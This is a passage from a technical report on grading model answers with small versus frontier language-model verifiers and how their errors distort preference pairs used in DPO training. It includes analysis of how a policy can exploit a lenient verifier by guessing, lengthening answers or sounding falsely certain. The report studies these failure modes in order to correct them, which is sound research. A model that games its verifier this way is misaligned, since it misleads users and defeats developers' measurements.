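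A hypothetical example shows why that omission matters. Suppose half of the 400,000 responses are correct, and a string check accepts 80% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. The string check settles 160,000 responses, so the model has 40% fewer to check. If the model accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 6% of correct ones, it wrongly rejects 2,400 of the 40,000 correct responses it checks. The combined system then has a false negative rate of 1.2%, compared with 6% for the model alone. The false positive rate stays at 10%, because the model still checks all 200,000 wrong responses and accepts 20,000 of them.

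In practice, the false negative rate would probably fall less than this, because answers that a string check wrongly rejects may also be harder for a model to judge. The assumption that the string check never accepts a wrong answer is more realistic. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) had a program accept any response that contained a reference answer, and only 11 of its 7,500 verdicts on factual questions were false positives. A policy that tended to list several candidate answers would produce more false positives.

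### Two verifiers and a tiebreaker

*DAFE* tests a different division of labour, also known as CLEV, in which two verifiers grade each response and a third grades it only if they disagree. Because there are only two possible verdicts, two matching votes already form a majority of three, so the result is the same as if all three had graded every response.

The method calls a third verifier only when the first two disagree, so it averages 2 + *d* calls per response, where *d* is the share of responses on which they disagree. Badshah and Sajjad used Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B as the first two verifiers and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the third. Disagreement reached 20.3% on TriviaQA and 44.3% on FreshQA, so the method saved 27% and 19% of the calls a full panel would have needed. It can save at most a third, and it always needs at least twice as many calls as a single verifier.

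In return, the combined verdicts agreed with people better than a single verifier's did. For Llama's responses to TriviaQA, kappa was 0.68 for the combination, 0.55 for Llama alone and 0.30 for Mistral alone. On HotpotQA, kappa was 0.95 for the combination and 0.90 for the best single verifier. Mistral's TriviaQA result is far below the 0.79 to 0.89 that the same two researchers reported for it a year earlier on smaller samples. They point out that most TriviaQA responses were correct, which makes kappa unstable.

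Mistral was the only small model in this experiment, so the results don't show how well two small verifiers would do. At current prices, a developer could also choose a much more expensive tiebreaker. Two verifiers at Luna's price would cost \$34, and using GPT-5.6 Sol on a tenth of the responses would add \$68, for a total of \$102 instead of the \$680 it would cost to use Sol on all of them. But if the first two verifiers make the same mistake, the response never reaches the tiebreaker.

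### Why more votes add little

Panels of small models became popular after Verga and colleagues proposed one, called PoLL, in 2024. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that in their work, panels of small, varied models outperformed single large ones on six datasets. The hope was that models from different families would make different mistakes, which a majority vote would remove.

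Kohli tested this hope with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. To express how much the models' errors overlapped, Kohli calculated an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of verifiers and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and nine verifiers count as nine. On the main dataset $\rho$ was 0.39, so nine verifiers were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

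All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

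Frontier models may share even more of their errors than small models do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right on about 92% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they counted as only 1.4 independent votes, while ten verifiers built from five small open-weight models counted as about 3.5. Training the same model twice from different random seeds did not make the errors independent either, as the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

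The correlation between a frontier model and a small one was only 0.07, so a mixed panel of eleven had more effective votes than the three frontier models. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the frontier models, because the small models were much less accurate. The effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a panel contains, and a majority vote can waste that evidence by giving less accurate models the same weight as the others.

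These correlations also determine how well a tiebreaker can work. Suppose two verifiers are each wrong on 5% of responses and a perfect tiebreaker settles every disagreement. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of responses. With a correlation of 0.39, both would be wrong on 2.1%, so more than two-fifths of each verifier's errors would go uncorrected.

Neither study gave the models reference answers, and models' errors may overlap less when they compare short texts than when they make judgements. But if a reference answer is wrong, every verifier that follows it makes the same error.

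### Escalation to a frontier model

A pipeline can also run a small verifier on every case and pass only the doubtful ones to a frontier model. If it passes on a share *e* of the cases, the total cost is the small verifier's cost plus *e* times the cost of running the frontier model on every case. With Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, passing on 5% of the cases would cost \$51 in total.

It is hard to tell which cases are doubtful. Kohli describes one method, Trust or Escalate, which uses a model's own confidence and has statistical guarantees, although confidence helps little when a model is sure of a wrong verdict. Another possible signal is disagreement between the verifier and a string check. Moon's verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was wrong about four times as often on responses where the two disagreed as on a random sample. Based on the accuracies of Qwen and the string check, these disagreements probably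 made up 13% to 19% of all responses. If so, escalating them would have the frontier model recheck more than half of Qwen's mistakes, for less than a fifth of the price of using it on every response.

That is a rough estimate from small samples. A developer building preference pairs could also spend less by discarding the disputed responses. With eight responses to a question, enough undisputed ones often remain to form a pair, but this would remove many correct answers with unusual wording.

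### Proofs, where there is no short reference

Saving money by using a small model as the verifier is easier when the verifier has a reference solution. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers without one. They had two frontier models and four open-weight models of 20 to 122 billion parameters check proofs that experts had graded, giving them only the problem and the proof.

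The open-weight models were up to about 10% behind the frontier models in balanced accuracy. Qwen3.5-35B, the weakest, averaged 76.6% (J = 0.53), and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 87.7% (J = 0.75). The gap was wider in consistency, up to about 25%, where consistency is the share of proofs on which a model gave the same verdict three times in a row.

Most of the difference came from the open-weight models accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often on average. Their rate of rejecting correct proofs was almost the same. They sometimes repeated a flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing step themselves and treated the proof as complete.

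Naik and colleagues largely closed the gap by having the same model grade each proof several times. Their final system makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with prompts for particular kinds of flaw, and accepts a proof only if at least 8 calls approve it. This raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and consistency by up to 15.9%, which brought Qwen3.5-35B level with frontier models on some datasets. The high threshold counteracts the model's tendency to accept too many proofs, so the system can gain from repeated votes by one model even if many of its errors are correlated.

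Twelve calls to a small model save money only if each costs less than a twelfth of a frontier call. Luna's prices are a twentieth of GPT-6 Sol's, so twelve Luna calls would save 40%, compared with 95% for a single call. The researchers also needed 600 graded proofs to develop and choose the prompts.

### The cost of an audit

Every comparison so far depends on knowing how often the verifier errs, and finding out requires responses that people have labelled. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, the number needed is about

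$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a false positive rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points requires labels on 456 wrong responses, because correct ones contain no information about false positives. If half of the policy's responses are wrong, people have to label about 912, which also supplies enough correct responses to estimate a 5% false negative rate to within the same margin. If only a tenth are wrong, they have to label about 4,560.

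Chandak and colleagues' annotators spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response. At that speed and an assumed wage of \$40 an hour, an audit of 912 labels costs about \$610 and one of 4,560 costs about \$3,040, more than four times the cost of all of GPT-5.6 Sol's direct verdicts. Using a frontier model doesn't avoid this expense, because its error rates on a particular policy's responses are also unknown until someone measures them.

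Labelling one response from each of many questions gives a much better estimate, for the same labour, than labelling all eight responses to a few questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based verifier's failures on eight responses to one problem had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for effective votes, 456 responses in groups of eight would then be worth only about 97 independent ones.

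A frontier model could label the 912 responses for about \$26, even with Astra reasoning at length. Comparing those labels with a small verifier's verdicts would reveal many of the verifier's errors, but any mistake the two models share would count as a correct verdict. People would still need to label at least part of the sample, including some responses on which the models agree.

Once *a* and *b* are known, they can correct a measured accuracy, because the observed rate is *a* plus J times the true rate:

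$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - a}{J}$$

For a verifier with a false positive rate *a* of 10% and a false negative rate *b* of 6%, J is 0.84. If it accepts 30% of a policy's responses, the corrected accuracy is (30% − 10%)/0.84, or 23.8%. If it accepts 90%, the corrected accuracy is 95.2%. The correction lowers the first figure because most responses are wrong, so false positives outnumber false negatives, and raises the second because most responses are correct and false negatives are more common.

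An error of 2 points in *a* would move the corrected 23.8% to about 22.0% or 25.6%. A weaker verifier magnifies such errors. With an *a* of 41% and a *b* of 1%, an observed rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 15.5%, and the same 2-point error moves that estimate to 12.5% or 18.3%. The correction also assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for the measured responses as for the audited ones, which may no longer be true after training changes the policy.

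Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a verifier no more capable than the model it evaluates cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, whatever statistical correction is used. This limit need not apply when the verifier compares answers with a reference answer, because the reference can make a small verifier more accurate at checking than the model is at answering.

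### When the frontier model is worth its price

The price of a frontier verifier can be compared with the number of wrong verdicts it prevents. Let *x* be the share of correct responses, and let S and F stand for the small and the frontier verifier. The cost of each wrong verdict avoided is

$$\frac{C_F - C_S}{N\,\big[(1-x)(a_S-a_F) + x\,(b_S-b_F)\big]}$$

Suppose half of the 400,000 responses are correct, the small verifier has an *a* of 10% and a *b* of 6%, and the frontier model has an *a* of 4% and a *b* of 3%. The small verifier then makes 32,000 mistakes and the frontier model makes 14,000. At the prices of Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, direct verdicts from the frontier model cost \$663 more, or about 4 cents for each of the 18,000 mistakes avoided. Having a person check the small verifier's verdicts at random would cost about \$8 for each mistake found.

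If the two verifiers differed by only half a percentage point on both rates, each avoided mistake would cost 33 cents with direct verdicts and \$2.31 if the frontier model reasoned first. An audit with a margin of 2 points could not confirm a difference that small. The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a developer who considers one more harmful in training can give it more weight.

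It is reasonable to use the small verifier unless an audit on the policy's own responses shows a clear difference in *a* or *b*. If it does, the next step is to escalate disputed verdicts. Paying for the frontier model throughout makes sense only if the remaining mistakes would cost more than avoiding them. For a single job of this size, a clear difference will usually justify the extra \$663. Over 100 rounds of training, the frontier model would cost \$68,000 instead of \$1,700, which makes escalation much more attractive. If the audit shows that most of the mistakes come from wrong or incomplete references, the money is better spent on correcting those.

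## How verdict errors turn into wrong preference pairs

The effect of a wrong verdict on preference data depends on the other response in the pair. If the verifier accepts a wrong response, the pipeline usually pairs it with another wrong one, which makes a tied pair. The pair is reversed only if the other response is correct and the verifier rejected it.

### What the pairs contain

The derivation that follows, like the worked examples based on it, is this report's own. Suppose the policy answers one question many times and a share *p* of its responses are correct. The pipeline draws one accepted and one rejected response at random. Assume for now that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. The accepted response is then correct with probability *P*, and the rejected response is wrong with probability *N*:

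$$P = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}, \qquad N = \frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{(1-p)(1-a)+pb}$$

Call a pair correct if its chosen response is correct and its rejected response is wrong. With *a* and *b* both at 5%, the pairs divide as follows:

| Pair | Share | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | *PN* | 67.5% | 90.3% | 67.5% |
| Tied, both wrong | (1 − *P*)*N* | 32.0% | 4.75% | 0.4% |
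| Tied, both correct | *P*(1 − *N*) | 0.4% | 4.75% | 32.0% |
| Reversed | (1 − *P*)(1 − *N*) | 0.19% | 0.25% | 0.19% |

On the hard question, 1,000 responses include 100 correct ones and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 95 correct responses and 45 wrong ones, so almost a third of the accepted responses are wrong. Nearly all the rejected responses are wrong too, so most bad pairs consist of two wrong responses. On the easy question, the verifier rejects 95 wrong responses and 45 correct ones, and most bad pairs consist of two correct responses.

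Reversed pairs are rare because the verifier must misjudge both responses to produce one. The ratio of reversed pairs to correct pairs is *ab*/((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)), which does not depend on *p*. This verifier therefore produces one reversed pair for every 361 correct ones, however hard the question is. The ratio of pairs with two wrong responses to correct pairs is (1 − *p*)/*p* × *a*/(1 − *b*), which grows quickly as *p* falls.

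A verifier's errors thus do harm mostly through ties, with false positives causing most of the harm on hard questions and false negatives on easy ones. Which of two verifiers is better can therefore depend on how hard the questions are. Of the two invented verifiers from the first section, one had an *a* of 41% and a *b* of 1% (J = 0.58), and the other had an *a* of 10% and a *b* of 6% (J = 0.84).

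| Pair | First verifier, *p* = 0.2 | Second verifier, *p* = 0.2 | First verifier, *p* = 0.9 | Second verifier, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.5% | 69.0% | 82.9% | 61.8% |
| Tied, both wrong | 62.1% | 29.4% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Tied, both correct | 0.2% | 1.1% | 12.7% | 37.1% |
| Reversed | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The second verifier has the higher J and is much better on the hard questions. The first produces more correct pairs on the easy ones, because it rejects only 1% of correct responses. The better choice depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, and on whether a pair of two wrong responses does more harm in training than a pair of two correct ones.

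### Questions that should yield no pair

If the policy answers a question correctly every time, or wrongly every time, a perfect verifier gives every response the same verdict and the question yields no preference pairs. An imperfect verifier can create pairs from such a question, but they are all tied, because both responses are correct or both are wrong. With a false positive rate of 5%, the verifier has a 34% chance of accepting at least one of eight wrong responses.

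A policy may consistently get some questions right and others wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, it always gets 400 wrong, always gets 400 right, and gets 200 right half the time. It gives eight responses to each question, the verifier judges 95% of them correctly, and the pipeline forms one pair per question when the verdicts differ. The 800 questions with consistent results produce about 269 pairs, all of them tied because both responses are right or both are wrong. The other 200 questions produce about 198 pairs, of which 179 are correct. Overall, only 38% of the pairs are correct.

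The calculation treats the eight verdicts as independent, but a policy that puts high probability on one answer may repeat it word for word. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, those repeats produce no pair. With such a verifier, false pairs come from differences in wording, such as when it accepts a bare name but rejects a full sentence giving the same name.

### When errors follow length or tone

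Errors usually depend on more than correctness. Suppose half of the responses are long and half are short, among both correct and wrong ones, and the verifier is more lenient towards the long ones:

| Response | Long | Short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses accepted | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Correct responses rejected | 1% | 9% | 5% |

Length now influences which response the pipeline marks as chosen. An audit that measured only the average *a* and *b* would not reveal this, and the shares of correct, tied and reversed pairs would be the same as before. Among pairs that contain one long and one short response, a perfect verifier would result in the long response being chosen in half. With this verifier, the long response is chosen in 58% of these pairs at *p* = 0.5, and in 66% at *p* = 0.1 or 0.9, where ties are more common.

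Most of this length bias comes from the bad pairs. In pairs of two wrong responses that differ in length, the longer one is chosen about ten times as often as the shorter. These pairs contain no information about correctness, but they consistently favour the longer response, so a larger dataset does not average the bias away.

In Thakur and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 8B seemed lenient towards a wordy chat model. This may be an example of such errors, though length was only one possible cause of the leniency.

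Verdict errors can affect the policy's tone in the same way. If a verifier misclassifies "I think it was Wout Weghorst" as a refusal and rejects it, the pipeline may pair it with an accepted "It was definitely Wout Weghorst". Both responses are correct, and the pair trains the policy to sound certain. This could happen often on easy questions, where many bad pairs contain two correct responses. A verifier that accepts confident wrong answers more readily than hedged ones would have the same effect on hard questions.

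To look for such biases without checking every pair, a developer can hand-label responses to a sample of the same questions and measure how much longer the correct responses are than the wrong ones. If the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones by a much larger margin, the verifier's errors are a likely cause. The same comparison works for hedging words, lists or any other feature that a program can count.

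### Answers paired with "I don't know"

A pipeline can also teach the policy when to abstain by pairing an answer with "I don't know". It marks the answer as chosen if the verifier accepts it, and the abstention as chosen otherwise. Because a single verdict decides the order, every wrong verdict reverses the pair. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. With *a* and *b* both at 5%, this share is 5% for any *p*. That is twenty times the share of reversed pairs between two answers at *p* = 0.5.

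These errors also change how confident the policy should be before it answers. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and −*c* for a wrong answer. If it is correct with probability *q*, answering earns *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive when

$$q > t = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold *t* of 0.50, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.90. But the pipeline pays according to the verdict, and the verifier accepts the answer with probability *a* + J*q*. The policy therefore does best by answering when *a* + J*q* is above *t*, or

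$$q > \frac{t-a}{J}.$$

The same formula applies to preference pairs if the developer gives *c* times as much weight to pairs in which "I don't know" is the chosen response. With equal weights, *c* is 1.

| Penalty *c* | Intended threshold | *a* = 10%, *b* = 2% | *a* = 41%, *b* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

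The shift is small with the better verifier, but with the lenient one, a policy meant to answer only when it is more likely right than wrong would do best to answer once its confidence reaches 16%. The direction of the shift changes when the intended threshold *t* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.83 for the better verifier. If *t* is lower than that, the chance that a wrong answer will be accepted makes guessing worthwhile. If *t* is higher, the risk of a large penalty for a correct answer makes the policy too cautious, and above 1 − *b* the policy does best never to answer.

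A developer who has measured *a* and *b* can correct for this by setting the penalty for a threshold of *a* + J*t* instead of *t*. With the better verifier, the penalty becomes about 1.17 instead of 1 for an intended threshold of 0.50, and about 8.3 instead of 9 for 0.90. The correction works only if the verifier's error rates are the same for answers the policy is unsure of as for the rest.

The threshold also assumes that the policy can usefully estimate its own chance of being right, which training on correctness alone may not teach it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, so that a user could discard answers below a threshold. After ordinary RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 1.00 on correct answers and 0.98 on wrong ones. The paper's own method, RLSR,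 increases both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one when the policy ranks that answer as more confident than others in the same batch. With RLSR, the averages were 0.89 and 0.52. These comparisons use only questions that all the compared methods got right or all got wrong, so they do not reflect differences in accuracy.

### A small verifier in the selective prediction study

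Luo and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to verify answers in part of their evaluation. They did not build preference pairs, and their training rewards came from exact match and a program that checks maths. Llama received the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, without the policy's reasoning, and replied "YES" or "NO". Two larger models, Qwen2.5 32B and gpt-oss-20b, then rechecked the same answers.

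The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, averaged over TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two multiple-choice benchmarks. This area is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident, the three most confident and so on, so lower is better. RLCR is an earlier method that extends the RLVR reward with a penalty for badly calibrated confidence.

| Verifier | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
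|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

RLSR came first with every verifier, and Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that their result does not depend on one verifier's systematic errors. The order of the methods stayed the same, but the error levels were much higher with the larger verifiers, and RLSR's lead over RLVR shrank from 0.05 to 0.02.

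That shrinkage suggests that the small verifier's errors depended on more than whether an answer was correct. If they had depended only on correctness, every measured error rate would be *b* + J times the true one, and a weak verifier would understate the differences between methods. Here the measured differences were largest with the weakest verifier. It probably accepted more wrong answers from the RLSR policy, or more of that policy's most confident wrong answers, than from the other policies. The verifier was not given the stated confidence, so the cause must lie in the answers.

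Alternatively, Llama could have been accurate and gpt-oss inaccurate. To produce these figures, gpt-oss would then need a J of about 0.4 and would have to reject about 40% of correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with its 95.4% agreement with reviewed labels in Moon's study. The conclusion that Llama was the inaccurate one is still an inference, because there are no human labels to check it against and the averages are rounded to two decimals. A pipeline that used the same small verifier to sort responses into pairs could have favoured a type of answer in the same way, and its developer would have had no second verifier's verdicts to reveal the bias.

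### Which pairs to keep

A pipeline can reduce the damage from wrong verdicts through its choice of pairs. For the 1,000 questions described above, with eight responses each and error rates of 5%, different rules would give roughly these results:

| Rule | Pairs | Correct pairs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest score, no minimum gap | 1,000 | at most 198 | at most 20% |
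| One random accepted and one random rejected response | 468 | 179 | 38% |
| All accepted-rejected combinations | 4,928 | 2,527 | 51% |
| One random pair, if at least two responses are accepted and two rejected | 232 | 168 | 72% |
| One random pair, two verifiers agree, error correlation 0.39 | 323 | 189 | 59% |
| One random pair, two verifiers agree, independent errors | 213 | 196 | 92% |

One way to build preference pairs is to match every correct response with every incorrect one. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early example, sampling 16 solutions to each maths or programming problem in each of three rounds. If four of eight responses are correct, there are 16 combinations, while a single correct response gives only seven. Questions with evenly split verdicts therefore contribute more pairs, and their pairs are the most reliable. In the table, using all combinations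 raises the share of correct pairs from 38% to 51%. However, one wrong verdict now affects many pairs. If one of four accepted responses is wrong, it appears in four of the 16 pairs.

*V-STaR* did not face this problem in the same form, because its labels came from reference answers and test cases instead of a language model's verdicts. It also used the pairs to train a model that ranked solutions. Hosseini and colleagues found that this model's ability to solve problems began to decline after a small number of training updates, even as its ranking improved. Pairs that are good enough to train a verifier are evidently not always good for training a policy.

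**Highest against lowest score.** If a verifier gives scores instead of verdicts, the pipeline can pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A wide gap makes it more likely that the two differ in quality, but the responses in between are discarded. Unless the pipeline requires a minimum gap, every question yields a pair, even when all eight responses are right or all are wrong. Picking the extremes also selects the responses whose scores contain the largest errors. If scores rise with length, the pipeline will tend to choose the longest response that looks acceptable.

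For factual questions, *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) sampled four responses and had a language model rank them, with further checks against Wikipedia. The top response became the chosen response, and the rejected response was one with nearly as high a probability under the reference policy. Such a pair gives a stronger training signal than one with an obviously bad answer. It may also be riskier on easy questions, where the response closest in probability to a correct answer could be the same answer in other words.

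In the pairs that Abas and colleagues examined, human agreement rose with the ranking model's confidence, from 72% at a confidence of about 0.61 to 90% at about 0.88. A confidence threshold could therefore remove many bad pairs, but only about a tenth of the pairs were in the most confident group. Those pairs also had the widest probability gaps under the reference policy, so a high threshold would leave mostly easy comparisons. Abas and colleagues instead kept the uncertain pairs and gave them less weight in training, an approach related to losses that correct for noise.

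The pipeline can have two verifiers check each response and discard any response on which they disagree. If both have error rates of 5% and their errors are independent, the share of correct pairs on a hard question with *p* = 0.1 rises from 67.5% to 97.5%, and the pipeline discards 9.5% of responses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine models, the share rises only to about 83%. Asking the same model twice with the same prompt may add nothing, since its verdict may not change.

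On a hard question, wrong verdicts are concentrated among the accepted responses, so the second check only needs to cover those. At *p* = 0.1, they make up 14% of all responses, and rechecking them alone still raises the share of correct pairs to 97.0% if errors are independent. On an easy question, the pipeline should recheck the rejected responses instead. It can use the verifier's acceptance rate to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

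Another filter keeps a question only if the verifier accepts at least two of its eight responses and rejects at least two. This requires no further verdicts. In the example, it removes more than four-fifths of the pairs from one-sided questions and loses only 6% of the correct pairs. However, for questions that the policy answers correctly one time in ten, the chance of getting a pair falls from 70% to 31%, and the policy may have the most to learn from those questions. The filter also fails if the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time it occurs.

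### Preference pairs from an unreliable verifier

Thresholds can make even a very noisy verifier useful when each response contains many facts. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) used a fine-tuned medical model with 8 billion parameters to check each claim in summaries of hospital stays against the patient's records. The model labelled each claim as supported, not supported (contradicted by the records) or not addressed.

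The verifier's individual labels were poor. Even with a stricter setting for flagging contradictions, only about 29% of its flags were right, and it found only 18% of the contradicted claims. The pipeline therefore used the labels only to compare whole summaries. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts, and the pipeline scored each one. The score rose with supported claims and fell with contradicted claims, repetition and stock phrases.

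A pair had to meet four conditions:

- The chosen summary's score was at least 2 points higher.
- The two summaries differed by no more than six claims.
- The chosen summary had at most two claims labelled as contradicted, and at most one strict flag.
- The rejected summary had at least one strict flag.

This left 1,513 pairs, from 70% of the prompts. On average, the verifier labelled 0.5 claims as contradicted per chosen summary and 4.8 per rejected one. Many of those labels were probably wrong, but a difference of more than four is much stronger evidence than a single label. If five labels each had an independent 29% chance of being right, there would be an 82% chance that at least one was right.

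Liu, Ni and colleagues then trained policies on pairs from the same 1,513 prompts, each time leaving out a different part of the method. The table gives the share of claims in the new summaries that each verifier labelled as contradicted, averaged over three training runs.

| How the pairs were chosen | Original verifier | GPT-4o | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 1.3% | 7.4% | 0.018 |
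| Random pairs | 10.3% | 10.2% | 0.084 |
| No limits on contradicted claims or flags | 2.0% | 7.1% | 0.008 |
| No controls on claim count or repetition | 1.6% | 8.6% | 0.090 |

The verifier's noisy labels clearly helped, since random pairs did much worse. The strict flags seem to have added little, because evaluation with GPT-4o showed no significant difference without them. The controls on content mattered more. Without them, the chosen summaries contained on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, so a summary could be chosen partly because it made fewer claims. The gap in contradicted claims between chosen and rejected summaries was also wider than with the full method, so these pairs would have looked better if judged by that gap alone.

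The original verifier also detected little of the damage. It put the two policies at 1.3% and 1.6%, while GPT-4o detected a clearer difference and the repetition score was five times as high. A developer who uses the same verifier to build the pairs and test the result can miss the faults that the verifier introduced.

The main policy's rate of contradicted claims also fell further as measured by the original verifier (from 10.7% to 1.9%) than as measured by GPT-4o (from 11.6% to 6.4%). The two verifiers were given different evidence, so their figures are not directly comparable. Two researchers who compared summaries without knowing their source preferred the trained policy's summaries for faithfulness in 56 of 100 judgements and the original policy's in 18. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, the rate measured by GPT-4o fell much less, from 11.2% to 10.2%.

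There is less to average with short factual answers, because each response receives only one verdict. The nearest equivalent is to group responses that give the same answer and apply the majority verdict to the whole group. If the verifier accepts "Wout Weghorst" in five wordings and rejects it in a sixth, the sixth verdict is probably wrong, and applying the majority verdict keeps the pipeline from pairing two correct responses. Grouping does not help when the verifier rejects a correct answer such as "Jicheng" in every wording because the reference is "Peking".

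## What models learn from preference pairs with errors

DPO treats every pair as correctly labeled. A reversed pair, which marks the less correct response as preferred, contradicts the correct pairs in the dataset, so a large enough majority of correct pairs can outweigh it. In a tied pair, neither response is more correct, so the label doesn't contradict the other pairs, and the policy learns from whatever other differences the two responses have.

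### Reversed pairs weaken a preference

Suppose every pair contains one correct and one wrong response, and a random share *e* of the pairs is reversed. If a response would win a comparison with probability *p* under error-free labels, it wins in the data with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

On a factual question the correct response should always win, so *p* is 1 and the observed share is 1 − *e*. Let *m* be the policy's margin, which is β*h* of the correct response minus β*h* of the wrong one in the DPO loss. The average loss is then

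$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest at

$$m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

Without errors, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so there is no best value. If 10% of the pairs are reversed, the best margin is about 2.2. Beyond that point, the extra loss on the reversed pairs outweighs the gain on the correct ones.

A margin of 2.2 is still a strong preference. With β at 0.1, training has multiplied the odds of the correct response over the wrong one by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. In theory, a policy should still rank correct responses above wrong ones as long as fewer than half of the pairs are reversed.

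Published experiments usually reverse 10% to 40% of the preference pairs. A verifier reverses a pair only when it misjudges both responses, so it has to be poor to reverse as many. The table shows how high its error rate must be, assuming that the rate is the same for correct and wrong responses and that errors are independent. It counts only pairs with one correct and one wrong response.

| Share reversed | Best margin | *a* and *b* | J |
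|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5.9 | 5% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 45% | 0.10 |

Pairs that set an answer against "I don't know" are more exposed, since a single wrong verdict reverses them.

The theory also assumes unlimited data. A real dataset may contain each pair only once, and a large model can memorise a reversed pair even when most other pairs are labelled correctly. DPO makes this more likely because it gives extra weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels.

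### Tied pairs teach whatever separates the responses

To see what a tied pair does, suppose a simplified policy can adjust the score of each answer separately, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When asked which Dutch player scored against Argentina, the policy answers "Wout Weghorst" 20% of the time, "Virgil van Dijk" 40%, and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" 40%. The verifier wrongly accepts the third answer, and the pipeline pairs it with the second.

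DPO raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one by the same amount. Once each score has moved by 1, the policy gives the two-name answer 75.8% of the time, "Virgil van Dijk" 10.3% and "Wout Weghorst" 13.9%. The correct answer becomes less likely even though it was not in the pair.

The effect is different if the rejected answer was much more common than the chosen one. If the rejected answer started at 70% and the chosen one at 10%, the correct answer would first rise from 20% to 27.4%, then fall below 20% once each score had moved by more than about 1.9.

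A tied pair of correct responses can be harmless or even useful. If the policy gives two wordings of the right answer 40% of the time each and a wrong answer 20% of the time, the same update reduces the probability of the wrong answer to 13.9%. This suggests that accepting wrong responses on hard questions does more damage than rejecting correct ones on easy questions.

All of a language model's answers depend on the same parameters, so training on one preference pair also affects its answers to other questions. Training the policy to prefer the two-name answer could teach it to list several candidates whenever it is unsure.

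If the order of the responses in tied pairs is random, these lessons mostly cancel out. If the longer response is chosen in a share *s* of tied pairs, the best margin in favour of length is log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is zero when *s* is one half. The length-biased verifier in the previous section favoured the longer of two wrong responses about ten to one, which gives a best margin of about 2.3. This is slightly more than the margin for correctness when 10% of the pairs are reversed.

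A preference for length also generalises more easily than a fact, because the policy can give a longer answer to any question, while learning that Weghorst scored against Argentina helps with very few. A dataset with more correct pairs than tied ones could therefore still change the policy's style more than its accuracy. These conclusions follow from the loss function, and none of the experiments below tests tied pairs separately.

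### Experiments with random reversals

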